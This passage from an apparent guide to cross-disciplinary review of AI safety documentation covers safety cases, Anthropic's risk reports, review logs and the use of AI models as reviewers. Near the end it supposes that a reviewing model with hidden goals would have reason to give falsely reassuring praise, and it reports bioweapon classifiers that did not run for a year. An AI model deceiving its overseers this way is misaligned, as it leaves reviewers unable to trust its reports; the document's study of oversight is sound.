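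AI companies are open to the same criticism. One of Anthropic's arguments for Claim 3 is its experience with earlier models, which resembles the argument from thirty years of flying. This experience is reasonable evidence if Anthropic would have noticed problems with those models, and weak evidence otherwise. Another part of the August report describes a safeguard that was assumed to be working but was not. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that this was the most serious disclosure in the report. The setting that switched the classifiers off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic searched the stored transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse,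 but it raised its February rating for one category of weapons risk from "very low" to "low". Reviewers could not have found the error by reading the February argument, because finding it required checking the system itself.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that there are known remedies, including independent challenge. The Nimrod project did have an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to read the reports it was supposed to check. Hiring an outsider therefore achieves little unless the outsider has time to read, access to the evidence, and a duty to write down objections.

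Shorter safety cases would be easier to read. Haddon-Cave recommended that they be succinct, easy to understand and "document-lite", and that people who know the system write them rather than consultants. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would stop assuming the conclusion. Anthropic's term "risk report" has a similar effect, and its own experts write the document, but it is 186 pages long. Cutting the detail would make it less useful to some readers, such as the security blogger, who found the detailed accounts of incidents much more useful than the ratings. A short argument that links to the full evidence would serve both these readers and those who want a shorter document.

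The remaining remedy is to record doubts and keep them visible until someone resolves them. When BAE Systems handed over the safety case for the Nimrod, an aircraft it manufactured, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% were "unclassified". The doubts were in the file, but BAE didn't tell its customer at the handover meeting how many there were, and the customer accepted the work as finished. Before signing an AI safety case, a reviewer should ask how many doubts are unresolved and for the name of the person who has to resolve each one.

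## Writing for readers from other disciplines

Reviewers can't raise a doubt about a claim they have misread. Suppose a team wants its chatbot to notice when users are in crisis and show them a helpline number. An engineer describes the test results to the reviewers in one sentence:

> On a balanced validation set, the crisis classifier reaches 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

The engineer's colleagues will understand this at once, but the clinician and the lawyer probably won't.

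### Why a clear document can confuse other readers

Readers may already know an unfamiliar term's meaning by another name. Clinicians, for example, often use recall, the share of cases caught, but call it sensitivity. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. Three thought terms such as precision and recall were hard even for students of the field, and one had students who needed a cheat sheet.

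Familiar words can cause more trouble than unfamiliar ones. A lawyer who has never seen "recall" used as a performance metric will look it up, but a clinician who already has a meaning for "validation" won't think to check whether the document uses it differently.

| Word | Machine learning engineer | Lawyer | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A model's average error, or the chance of a harm combined with its severity | Exposure to lawsuits, fines or other liability | How often something bad happens in a group of patients |
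| Bias | A constant inside a neural network, or a systematic error in the output | Prejudice or unlawful discrimination | A flaw in a study that skews its result |
| Validation | Testing on data held back from training, often to choose settings | Confirmation that something has legal force | Evidence that a tool works on real patients |

The engineer uses "validation set" to mean conversations that the team didn't use for training. The clinician may think it means that somebody has tried the classifier on patients.

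A term can even change its meaning within one document. In *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a filter that flags damaging edits to Wikipedia. In one passage, they equate minimising false positives with catching all the damaging edits. Later, an editor they quote seems to use "false positives" in its usual sense, for good edits that the filter flags by mistake. Somebody who relied on the first definition could move the filter's threshold in the wrong direction. The phrase "good edits flagged by mistake" is longer than "false positives", but readers are less likely to reverse its meaning.

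The engineer's sentence also omits the base rate, which is how common crises are among the chatbot's users. "Balanced" means that half of the test conversations involved a crisis. The real share might be one in a thousand, and then most alerts would be false, as with the poison filter. The sentence also omits the number of test conversations. One expert interviewed by Crisan and colleagues initially thought a model performed well for a particular group, but withdrew that judgment after seeing how few examples there were.

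The engineer has also left out things that colleagues know from working on the project, such as who decided which conversations counted as a crisis and whether they were all in English. Colleagues are unlikely to notice these gaps when they read a draft. A better test is to give the draft to one person from another field and ask them to explain what the team wants to do.

### Boundary objects

People from different fields can use the same document without agreeing on everything in it. In 1989, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described how this works in a study of the early years of a zoology museum at the University of California, Berkeley. The museum depended on scientists, amateur collectors and trappers, who had different training and aims. They cooperated partly through what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, things that several groups use for different purposes, such as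 specimens, maps and standard field notes. A trapper could record where an animal had been living without knowing which theory the museum's director hoped to test.

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents dataset documents designed as boundary objects, which readers from different disciplines can each use for their own purposes, and reports lessons from more than 20 of them. The poison filter's record works the same way, since the clinician and the lawyer can base different objections on the same count of blocked requests.

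Different experts also look for different things, so a document they share is more useful as a check. Winecoff and Bogen describe a project to design documentation for healthcare data. The machine learning experts cared most about what the dataset contained, while the healthcare experts focused on the diagnoses and how people had collected the data. A document written only for the machine learning experts would have given the healthcare experts little to check.

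But a boundary object can hide disagreement. If a lawyer and a security engineer both approve the words "low risk", the lawyer may mean that a lawsuit is unlikely and the engineer that an attack is unlikely. Reviewers need shared definitions only for the words in the conclusion.

### How far documentation helps people work together

Winecoff and Bogen's synthesis covers 51 publications. Of these, 37 propose a documentation framework, and eight of the 37 include some evidence from practice. The other 14 are empirical studies, so 22 publications include evidence. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for relevance and stopped when new ones added no new themes. The synthesis is therefore a good guide to the arguments and common problems, but it can't show how often documentation succeeds.

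One argument for documentation is that it helps people collaborate, because no single group oversees every stage of a system's development. A document can carry information between teams that seldom meet and give readers enough background to ask developers better questions. Writing it can also expose trade-offs. These arguments are plausible, but Winecoff and Bogen found only limited evidence directly linking documentation to better governance. Most of the empirical studies also looked at a single point in time, so they provide little evidence about whether a team's documents improve with practice.

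*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) reports the best experiment on whether documents help readers notice problems. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a request from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to recognise repeat thieves by their faces and predict suspicious behaviour. The engineers also received 171 photographs to consider as training data, which Boyd had chosen so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet acknowledging that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white.

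Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. The engineers' comments as they worked make it more convincing. Four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they first raised a problem. One engineer dismissed much of it as irrelevant, then read that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs and began to feel uncomfortable. One engineer without a datasheet looked at the photographs and called the data "almost uniformly distributed".

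All 12 engineers without a datasheet mentioned an ethical problem by the end of the interview, though five did so only when Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. A direct question to each reviewer may therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does, and it takes a minute to write. According to Winecoff and Bogen, engineers in both groups struggled to come up with concrete plans for dealing with the problems they noticed. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

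A document can reassure readers more than it should. One of Boyd's engineers took the datasheet's existence as a sign that somebody had already discussed some of the concerns. Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023), in *Designerly Understanding*, found a related problem among 23 people who design products that use AI. The researchers asked each of them to invent a feature, based on a text-summarising model, that would help social media users understand the articles they share. The designers had the model's documentation and 20 examples of its output. Of the six designers with little experience of designing with AI, five looked at no more than one example, compared with two of the other 17. Yet three of the six felt they understood the model well, compared with two of the 17.

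These groups are small, and Liao and colleagues don't claim the pattern holds generally. Still, an author shouldn't rely much on a reviewer's assurance that everything is clear. It is safer to ask the reviewer to write one sentence saying what the team proposes and what could go wrong.

Many of the designers had worked with data scientists in their own companies, and they often described reading documentation as worse than talking to one. Other studies in Winecoff and Bogen's synthesis found that AI practitioners tend to skim a document and then arrange a meeting. This is a problem for asynchronous review, where readers have to rely on the document more than most are used to. Two of the designers found a partial substitute for conversation. When they couldn't use a model directly, they wrote their own test inputs and asked engineers for the outputs. A clinician could do the same with ten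 messages from imaginary patients, and wouldn't need to be free at the same time as the engineer.

Readers can also help write the document. Shen and colleagues ran four online workshops in which 15 members of the English and Dutch Wikipedias had to recommend a threshold for the filter on damaging edits. Each person used an interactive tool to see what different thresholds would do, chose one, and produced a model card that included their reasons. The group then compared the cards in a table and wrote a joint proposal, which could list up to three options if they disagreed.

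Workshop participants wanted different things from the filter, which a single error rate would have hidden. One English editor wanted as few interruptions as possible. Another wanted to see plenty of flagged edits and judge each one, but thought new moderators should get fewer because so many decisions would overwhelm them. The 14 survey respondents rated their understanding of the system at 5.36 out of 10 on average before the workshops and 7.64 afterwards. The number who prioritized overall accuracy fell from nine to five.

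There was no comparison group, participants rated their own understanding, and the workshops were live discussions lasting two to three hours. The improvement may have come more from the discussion than from the cards. But participants did the first step alone, so that step would suit asynchronous review. Each reviewer could choose a threshold and write down the reason before seeing the others' choices.

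### What regulators and campaigners look for

Plainer language won't satisfy a reader who wants different information. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed six people from law and regulation and 13 from civil society organisations in 2023. Each participant chose a type of document, such as a model card or a system card, and thought aloud while reading a real example.

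One attorney asked "what policy choices are embedded in seemingly technical decisions". Others asked who had defined the problem the model was meant to solve, whose interests had shaped the choice of measures, and how much the data labellers earned. A researcher who read the system card for Instagram's feed liked its example of a ranking rule but wanted the full list, suspecting that Meta had picked a harmless one. Another objected that community groups worried about surveillance would not be much reassured by a face detector's accuracy, since "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better."

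Kawakami and colleagues sorted the complaints into four barriers. Companies put the needs of end users second, publish documents mainly for their more presentable models, treat transparency as enough to prevent harm, and use the documents to pass responsibility to users. An author can address the first and last, for example by explaining what the company decided before telling users to be careful. Executives decide whether to publish documents about a company's most troubling models, and its lawyers may object because a written admission of risk could increase the company's liability.

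Sixteen of the 19 participants were based in the United States. The interviewers worked at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part because a technology company was funding the research. The most hostile readers are therefore probably missing from the sample. The study recorded what participants thought of the documents but did not test how well they understood them.

### Choosing a format

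Before choosing a format, an author should find out who will read the document. Tanjaya's *Documentation for Better Transparency* describes three trials that Partnership on AI ran with the software company Intuit, the United Nations' humanitarian office, and Biologit, a drug-safety start-up. At the UN office and Biologit, the three most common difficulties included not knowing the intended audience and making technical information less technical. Listing their audiences and what each needed helped the teams see which information several groups would use and which only one would. Staff at the UN office, where experts review models that aid teams submit, realised that reviewers also had to word their feedback so that everyone could understand it.

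After identifying the readers, the author can write one document for all of them or a separate one for each group. Winecoff and Bogen point out that separate documents let people concentrate on what they know and can act on, but take longer to maintain. Separate documents can also leave readers unsure which one is authoritative. In a review, a lawyer and an engineer could also read slightly different accounts and approve different decisions.

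Standard headings make documents easier to search and compare. A standard field can also start a process automatically, so that ticking "health data" schedules a legal review. But a standard form may leave out whatever is unusual about a system. Winecoff and Bogen give the example of where data came from. This matters a lot for hospital records, because hospitals treat different kinds of patients, but it usually matters less for computer code. Fixed headings with room for extra sections are a reasonable compromise.

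A short document is more likely to get read. One participant in a study that Winecoff and Bogen cite expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of struggling to find something. But to keep a document short, the author must guess which details other people will need. In Winecoff and Bogen's example of a hospital dataset, the way staff recorded dates and times is essential for predicting how patients will fare over time, but matters much less for sorting patients into broad groups. Specialists in one field are bad at guessing which details matter in another, so they should link to anything they cut.

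Interactive documents let readers choose how much detail to see. Crisan and colleagues built an interactive model card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The card hid technical details until the reader asked for them, defined its terms, warned about results based on very few examples, and let people try their own sentences. Of 20 analysts with little or no formal training in machine learning, 18 found it easier to read and understand than the standard card, although four complained of too much information. Everyone saw the standard card first and then got a demonstration of the new one, which may have favored the new one. An interactive card also takes more work to build and maintain. If reviewers use one for a safety decision, the team should save what each of them saw, so that others can tell later which results the reviewers approved.

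### Layered documents

A layered document puts what everyone needs first and adds detail in stages, so the same text can serve readers who want a short account and readers who need a complete one. Ziosi and twelve co-authors used this method in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on California's SB 53. A note near the beginning describes three kinds of reader. Those who want a general understanding can stop after Part 1. Those who want to understand each component of the policy can also read the chapter introductions in Parts 2 and 3, which contain each chapter's core argument. Those who have to make difficult decisions about implementing the law can use the rest for reference.

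The documentation for a safety decision can have similar layers. For the crisis classifier, the first page would give the proposal, the expected numbers of people affected, and the remaining doubts. Each reviewer would then have half a page written for them, ending with a question. The full test results would come last. All the layers should have the same version number, and when a figure changes in the test results, somebody must correct it everywhere else it appears.

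The main danger is that an important warning ends up in a part of the document that few people read, such as the limitations section of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anything that might change a reader's mind about the conclusion belongs on the first page, even if explaining it takes a technical sentence.

### One sentence for two reviewers

The engineer can now rewrite the sentence about the crisis classifier. Counts of people are a good place to start. In 1998 the psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer reported that doctors interpreted medical tests correctly much more often when they saw counts of patients than when they saw percentages. Suppose the chatbot has a million users a day and about 1,000 of them are in crisis. The clinician would read this:

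> We expect about 1,000 of our million daily users to be in crisis. If the classifier works as well on real conversations as it did in our test, it will show the helpline number to about 900 of them and miss about 100. It will also show the number to about 10,000 people who are not in crisis. Our own staff decided which test conversations counted as a crisis, and no clinician has checked their choices. What is likely to happen to the 100 people we miss, and could the message harm any of the 10,000?

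The lawyer would read a different version:

> Each day the classifier will mark about 10,900 users as in crisis, and about 11 in 12 of those marks will be wrong. We keep each mark for 30 days, and our support staff can see which user it belongs to. We do not tell users about this. Do we need their consent, and must we let them see and correct the marks?

Both versions use the same test results, so the clinician and the lawyer can compare notes without finding conflicting numbers. The engineer couldn't have written either one just by replacing the difficult words in the original sentence, because that sentence doesn't mention how many users are in crisis, who labelled the conversations, or how long the company keeps the marks. The engineer has to ask other people for these facts, and may discover that nobody has decided how long to keep the marks.

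## Commenting and replying without a meeting

The clinician and the lawyer now each have half a page about the crisis classifier, ending with a question. Their answers will affect the decision only if somebody collects them, replies to them and checks that the promised changes happen.

### From comment to closed issue

The author first chooses the reviewers and decides which of them must respond. The clinician must respond, because nobody else on the list knows what tends to happen to people in crisis. A response from a second machine learning engineer would be welcome but optional.

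Each reviewer then gets a specific question. For *A Second Set of Eyes*, Bhat, Arawjo and colleagues (2026) interviewed technical writers, who write software manuals and depend on engineers and others to check them. Some had learned to ask precise questions, which take less effort to answer than a general request for comments. One asks engineers where a piece of information goes after a particular step, because only an engineer would know. Another had noticed that reviewers read the beginning of a long document carefully and then skim or give up. An author with four reviewers could therefore ask one to begin with the test results at the back.

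Each comment should quote the words it concerns and give the document version. Otherwise, once the author changes the number, readers can't tell what "this number can't be right" referred to.

Reviewers also mark whether an issue blocks the decision, meaning that the team shouldn't go ahead until someone has dealt with it. The author can't do this for them, since an engineer might mistake a clinician's most serious worry for a wording request. A reviewer who blocks a decision should say what would resolve the issue. The decision's owner can overrule a block, but only in writing and under their own name.

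Here is part of a log for the crisis classifier.

| Issue | Passage in version 2 | Blocks the decision? | Author's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: I would have labelled some of the test conversations differently. | "no clinician has checked their choices" | Yes, until two clinicians have labelled 200 of them | The clinicians disagreed with us about 23. By their labels, the classifier catches 84% of crises, so we would miss about 160 people a day instead of 100. We have corrected page 1. | Closed by the clinician in version 3 |
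| Lawyer: Users don't know that we mark them. | "We do not tell users about this" | Yes, until users get a notice | We have attached a draft notice. | Open. Lawyer to reply by 12 May |
| Security engineer: Too many support staff can see the marks. | "our support staff can see which user it belongs to" | No | No change. Staff need the marks to answer complaints. | Closed by the owner. The engineer still disagrees |

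The first issue changed a number that all the reviewers had relied on, so the author has to tell the other two about it.

Replies need a deadline as much as comments do. Without one, an author can leave an awkward question unanswered until the release date makes it irrelevant. The person who raised an issue should normally close it, because authors tend to think their own answers are satisfactory. If the two can't agree, the owner can close the issue and record the disagreement, as in the third row. Anthropic did something similar with its 2025 pilot sabotage report. It thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of its disagreements with the reviewers, but it published the report without waiting for consensus and released their reviews alongside it, so readers could judge the disagreements for themselves.

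The team should keep a fixed copy of every version that anyone reviewed, with a short list of what changed. Software can generate these lists, but the technical writers complained that the lists mix real changes with automatic formatting. One of them saves each edited file under a new name to keep track. Reviewers' own documents need fixed copies and lists of changes too. METR (2026) has kept public both the original and updated versions of one of its reviews of Anthropic, each with an appendix explaining how they differ.

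The choice of software can exclude people. Engineers' review tools often show the raw text and the lines that changed, and the technical writers found that product managers and other less technical colleagues struggled with them. Some writers copied the text into Google Docs or a PDF to get comments, then had to transfer the changes by hand, which can easily lose a comment. For a safety decision, it's simpler to put the document where the least technical reviewer can comment on it and ask the engineers to comment there too.

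### FeedbackLogs

*FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard way to record feedback on a machine learning system and what the team did about it. A FeedbackLog goes alongside a model card or similar document. It starts with a "starting point", which describes the data, the model and the performance measures before any feedback. It then has a record of each consultation and a final summary of the system after all the changes.

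Three practitioners filled in logs for projects they had worked on. In one of these projects, a national healthcare body was developing a WhatsApp chatbot for people with asthma. This is the first record, slightly simplified.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whom did the team ask, and why? | A clinician, to find out what details a useful chatbot should capture |
| How did it ask? | It explained the project and had the clinician go through a mock consultation |
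| What was the feedback? | A list of questions that clinicians and patients usually ask |
| First possible change | Judge the chatbot partly on whether it can provide these details. Effect: it could |
| Second possible change | Train the model further on a dataset of the details. Effect: unstable training |
| Outcome | The team made the first change |

The "how" field is unusual, but it is useful because it records what the team asked the reviewer. In the second record, the team asked the clinician what they would ask or explain with unlimited time. The clinician gave a different list, of basic questions that can make a big difference to patients' health but that clinicians rarely get to in a short appointment. A later reader who saw only the first list might have thought it covered everything a clinician considered important. Recording the request also lets readers spot leading questions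 and requests that left out something the reviewer needed to know.

The log includes changes the team considered and rejected. Barker and colleagues consider the explanation even more important when the team makes no change.

Barker and colleagues' only complete example shows how an objection can still get lost. It concerns an imaginary image-recognition model for vehicles, though they calculated the results from a real model and real data. A regulator requires more than 50% accuracy on a set of difficult pictures, and the model scores 34%. The company's compliance team objects to this and to the model's overconfidence in its predictions, which could cause serious accidents. The developers try several changes and combine two of them to reach 55%. The final summary reports the 55% but doesn't mention overconfidence. One of the changes they tried, softening the labels used in training, seems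 to have been meant for that problem, but they didn't adopt it. If the log had listed the two objections separately, the second would have had no response recorded beside it.

The template also has no field for whether an objection blocks the decision, or for whether the person who raised it accepts the answer. A team reviewing a release would need to add both. The log also measures the effect of a change by the system's performance, but some objections aren't about performance. For example, better recall would do little to address the objection of a lawyer who thinks nobody should be marking users as in crisis.

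Barker and colleagues interviewed three practitioners about using the logs. All three expected that one person would have to be responsible for each log, and two worried that this person would spend a lot of time chasing colleagues for their parts. They thought teams could fill in the log after a small consultation, but should fill it in during one that involved many people, so that everyone could refer to it. The interviews are a reasonable check that the idea is practical, but nobody has yet measured whether a FeedbackLog leads a team to act on more of the objections it receives.

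### What silence should count as

Even a good log doesn't help a review if the clinician never replies. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 31 experienced technical writers from start-ups, large companies and open-source projects, for 45 to 70 minutes each. They identified five stages in reviewing a software manual: the writer's own checks, a technical review by engineers, an editorial review, "play testing" by someone who follows the instructions as a new user would, and feedback after publication.

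They found that reviewers have no shared standard for judging whether a manual is accurate, complete or usable, although company style guides can settle disagreements about headings. Reviewers also don't have to take part, and writers have no authority to make them. Seventeen of the writers described reviewers who put their other work first. One said that some reviewers ignore requests or approve documents without reading them, typing "LGTM" (looks good to me).

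Reviewers may give the least scrutiny to people with a good reputation. One interviewee reads everything junior writers produce, but admitted, "For senior writers, my review is more like a rubber stamp." The same could easily happen when a respected safety researcher asks a lawyer to check a risk assessment.

Writers get colleagues to respond by persuading them, appealing to managers or applying social pressure. One writer posts in a channel with about 150 members, including senior executives, naming colleagues who haven't responded and warning them that their feature will miss the release. Bhat and colleagues point out that such tactics mainly get people to take part but don't ensure that they do it well.

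These accounts come from the writers, and the reviewers might say they were asked at bad times to help with somebody else's job. When Bhat and colleagues sent their findings to all 31 participants, 13 replied, and 12 agreed that the analysis matched their experience. The other agreed only partly and thought quality depends mostly on how well the writer understands the product. The study covered manuals, where a mistake usually matters less than in a safety decision, so AI companies may treat safety reviews more seriously. But a clinician with a full list of patients has the same reason to put off reading.

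A company can create the missing obligation to review by giving required reviewers paid time and holding the decision until they have replied. It can set a standard by telling them what to check. For the first page about the crisis classifier, they might check whether any number is wrong, whether the page leaves out anyone who could be harmed, and whether the conclusion follows.

The team still needs a rule for what happens when nobody replies. Many projects at the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, use "lazy consensus", which means a proposal goes ahead if nobody objects in time, often within 72 hours. This is sensible for a change the team can undo later, but it's a poor rule for releasing a model, particularly one that anyone can download, because the developer can't get the copies back.

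For safety decisions, silence from a required reviewer should count as a missing review. If a clinician doesn't reply, for example, the owner can send a reminder, find another clinician or go ahead, but if they go ahead, the record has to state that no clinician reviewed the decision. An approval should also describe what the reviewer did, for example, "I read page 1 and the instructions for labelling. I did not check the statistics." This takes perhaps 20 seconds longer to write than "LGTM", and the owner learns from it that somebody else should check the statistics.

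### Do reviewers need to meet to find faults?

Software engineers have tested whether reviewers need to meet by studying inspections, in which several people search a design or a program for faults. Traditionally, they read it alone and then met to go through it together. In 1993 Lawrence Votta of AT&T published a study of these meetings. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues report in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* that it covered 20 design inspections, and that only about 5% of the faults were discovered in the meetings.

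In a later AT&T study of more than 100 code inspections, the figure was 33%. Many of the meetings turned up nothing new, while in some the figure was as high as 80%. McCarthy and colleagues couldn't find a simple explanation for the difference between the studies, but they found a clue in a survey of developers. Some developers searched for faults while reading alone and used the meeting to report them. Others read mainly to become familiar with the code and searched for faults in the meeting, so they found more there.

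McCarthy and colleagues also reviewed their notes on the code inspections. In the 40% with enough information, only 30% of the faults first found in a meeting followed a visible group discussion. They suspected that many of the rest turned up simply because people were looking at the code a second time.

To test this, they divided 21 graduate students into teams of three and gave each team two software specifications to inspect, with 42 and 26 known faults. Some teams read alone to prepare and then searched for faults in a meeting. Some searched alone and then met, and others searched alone twice and never met. Each phase could last up to two and a half hours, so the teams without a meeting had as much time as the others. Across this trial and another with 27 professional developers, the inspections without meetings found more faults.

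Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, ran a similar experiment with 24 groups of three. The groups that met didn't find significantly more defects, and their reviews took significantly more effort. But they had significantly fewer false alarms (reported defects that weren't defects), and participants preferred meeting. An experiment with 24 groups could easily miss a small advantage in defects found, so this result doesn't prove that the two methods find equally many.

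The choice between the two may matter less than the choice of reviewers. When Adam Porter, Harvey Siy and colleagues analysed why some code inspections found more defects than others, the code and the people reviewing it explained about half of the variation, while the structure of the inspection explained about 3%.

These experiments support letting reviewers search for problems alone, as long as they actually search. The results apply best to errors in a safety document that resemble bugs in code, such as a wrong calculation or a test that doesn't match its description. One reader can find such an error and prove it to the others.

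The software inspection results are less useful for judging whether a risk is acceptable. The inspectors all had training in software, and the researchers could compare their reports with a list of known faults. Nobody has such a list for a release decision, and it's harder to tell what counts as a false alarm. If three engineers persuade a clinician to drop a worry about people in crisis, they may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or they may have removed the most important comment in the review. So in a cross-disciplinary review, fewer objections after a meeting don't necessarily mean progress.

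### Independent opinions and facts that only one person knows

Reading separately keeps reviewers' opinions independent. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). If three of them go along with the first person to comment, the chance falls to 30%. Bhat and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers who lack a basis for their own judgment tend to follow earlier comments. A shared document with comments visible from the first day therefore loses some of the benefit of asynchronous review.

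The Delphi method keeps opinions independent at first and still lets people learn from each other. Experts answer questions separately, a coordinator sends them an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and they then revise their answers. In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the research institute RAND described an early trial in which they asked seven experts, including economists and an electronics engineer, how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360.

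Agreement of this kind doesn't show that the answer is right, but there is some evidence that the Delphi method improves accuracy. In a 1999 review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Those experiments mostly concerned forecasts and estimates. A Delphi panel could reasonably estimate how many people in crisis will ignore a helpline number, but it can't settle whether the company should be marking users at all.

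Reviewers who read separately can miss the case against a decision when it depends on facts that different people hold. In the log above, the security engineer knows that attackers got into two support accounts last year, but thinks support data is mostly billing complaints. The clinician knows that some people in crisis are hiding it from a violent partner, but assumes that nobody outside the company will see the marks. The lawyer knows that the company keeps each mark for 30 days. Anyone who had all three facts would realise that an attacker could steal more than 300,000 marks, some of which could get somebody hurt. That might make the engineer's issue the most serious one in the log, even though it didn't block the decision and the owner closed it.

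Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and they have found that meetings are bad at uncovering one. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each student saw only some of his good points. Most of those groups chose somebody else, although their members had all the information between them. People tend to discuss what everybody already knows. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information. Whether people talked face to face or through a computer made no clear difference.

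So a meeting wouldn't reliably have brought the three facts together. Writing them down in one place is more likely to work, provided that someone reads them all. A review can do this in two rounds. In the first, reviewers comment without seeing each other's comments, and each also answers the question "What do you know about this that the other reviewers probably don't?" In the second, everyone reads the whole log and can raise new issues or change which ones block. Without the second round, only the author sees all the facts, and the author usually wants to finish. The round adds perhaps a week, and people may want to skip it because most of the comments are already in.

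### When to call a meeting

Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl say an inspection meeting is meant to agree on the defects, remove false alarms and spread knowledge through the team. They warn that a badly run meeting can lose defects people had already found. A team can avoid this by going through the log in the meeting and giving every open issue an outcome, even if it is that people still disagree.

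Microsoft's limit of two written rounds is a good general rule, but some problems shouldn't wait that long. If the lawyer and the engineer seem to mean different things by "risk", they can probably sort it out in a five-minute call. Several of the technical writers preferred a call when a comment was confusing, and one found that chat messages made the confusion worse. A call also makes sense when reviewers find a combination of facts like the one about support accounts in the second round, since three people have to work out together how bad it is. It also makes sense if the team learns that a model already in use is harming people, but in that case the team should act first and write the record that day.

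Only the people who disagree and a note-taker need to attend a meeting. Those who disagree should write down their positions beforehand, so that there is a record of any objection a confident speaker talks them out of. Afterwards the note-taker adds the outcome and the reasons to the log and gives the people who weren't there a chance to object.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model is always available to review a draft at short notice. Anthropic used one to review a draft of its August 2026 risk report and published the result. According to The Next Web, the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, or redacted too much, and the review took 24 minutes.

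Claude first disclosed its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the draft candid and largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that the report relied on a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data, and that this mechanism had repeatedly failed. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment when it could have published a less detailed account. Claude's review also revealed that senior people had argued on both sides about whether to raise the risk level.

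Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway.

This review was useful because it reported dissent among senior staff, which decision records tend to leave out and an outsider would have had little chance of finding. At least parts of the review were also easy to check against the report. thezvi, who worried that Anthropic's tests might be misleading in subtle ways, noticed that Claude had raised the same concern and cited two numbered sections.

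The most obvious objection to relying on Mythos 5's review is that it was one of the models whose alignment was in question. If it had hidden goals, it would have had a reason to reassure people, so its praise is weak evidence that the risk is low. Its criticisms are more useful because people with access can check them, whatever the model's motives. Anthropic also chose the reviewer, its instructions and what it could access. Companies that publish such reviews should include the instructions and say how many times they ran the review, so that readers can tell whether they are seeing only the most favorable of several.

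Technical writers have had more ordinary problems with AI feedback. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 31 of them, and 25 discussed its unreliability. Writers had to split long manuals into sections to fit a chatbot's limits, and one found that the chatbot then flagged explanations as missing when they appeared earlier in the manual. They also couldn't share confidential company documents with it, so its feedback drew on its training data instead of current information about the product. Others found it too agreeable. One said it would call a document complete without the information needed to tell what was missing. Claude's review partly addresses this, since it did find omissions when it had access to the company's records. But few companies will give a model that much access, and doing so is riskier when the model might be misaligned.

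A team also can't replace its reviewers by asking one model to play a lawyer, a clinician and a security engineer. The three roles would probably share the same blind spots, so their agreement would mean less than agreement between three people. The model may have been trained on a great deal of medicine, but it can't take into account what the clinician's patients said last week unless somebody has written it down. Teams ask several people to review a decision in order to learn facts like these.

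Models are more clearly useful for work that people would do badly or not at all. Before a draft goes out, a model can look for undefined terms, or for numbers on the first page that don't match the test results. Bhat and colleagues suggest that an assistant could also draft a question for each reviewer based on their role. The author should check these questions before sending them.

A model can also read far more than people can. After Anthropic found that its biological weapons classifiers hadn't run on contractors' conversations, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search about 133 million exchanges. People reading one exchange a minute would have needed more than a thousand working years. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests. Reading flagged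 transcripts shows how often the model raised a false alarm, but to find out how often it missed something, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

Reviewers outside the company are still needed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the risk report but had not done so for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time. Unlike Claude, an outside reviewer can publish an objection that the company would rather not print.

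## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. These are the best-documented reviews of an AI company's safety arguments conducted in writing. METR usually publishes its process as well as its conclusions, so anyone can see when it received a draft, what it asked, which objections led to changes, and what Anthropic had the right to delete. The reviews are less useful as a guide to cross-disciplinary work, because the reviewers were outside specialists in evaluating AI, not colleagues from many disciplines.

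### The pilot in 2025

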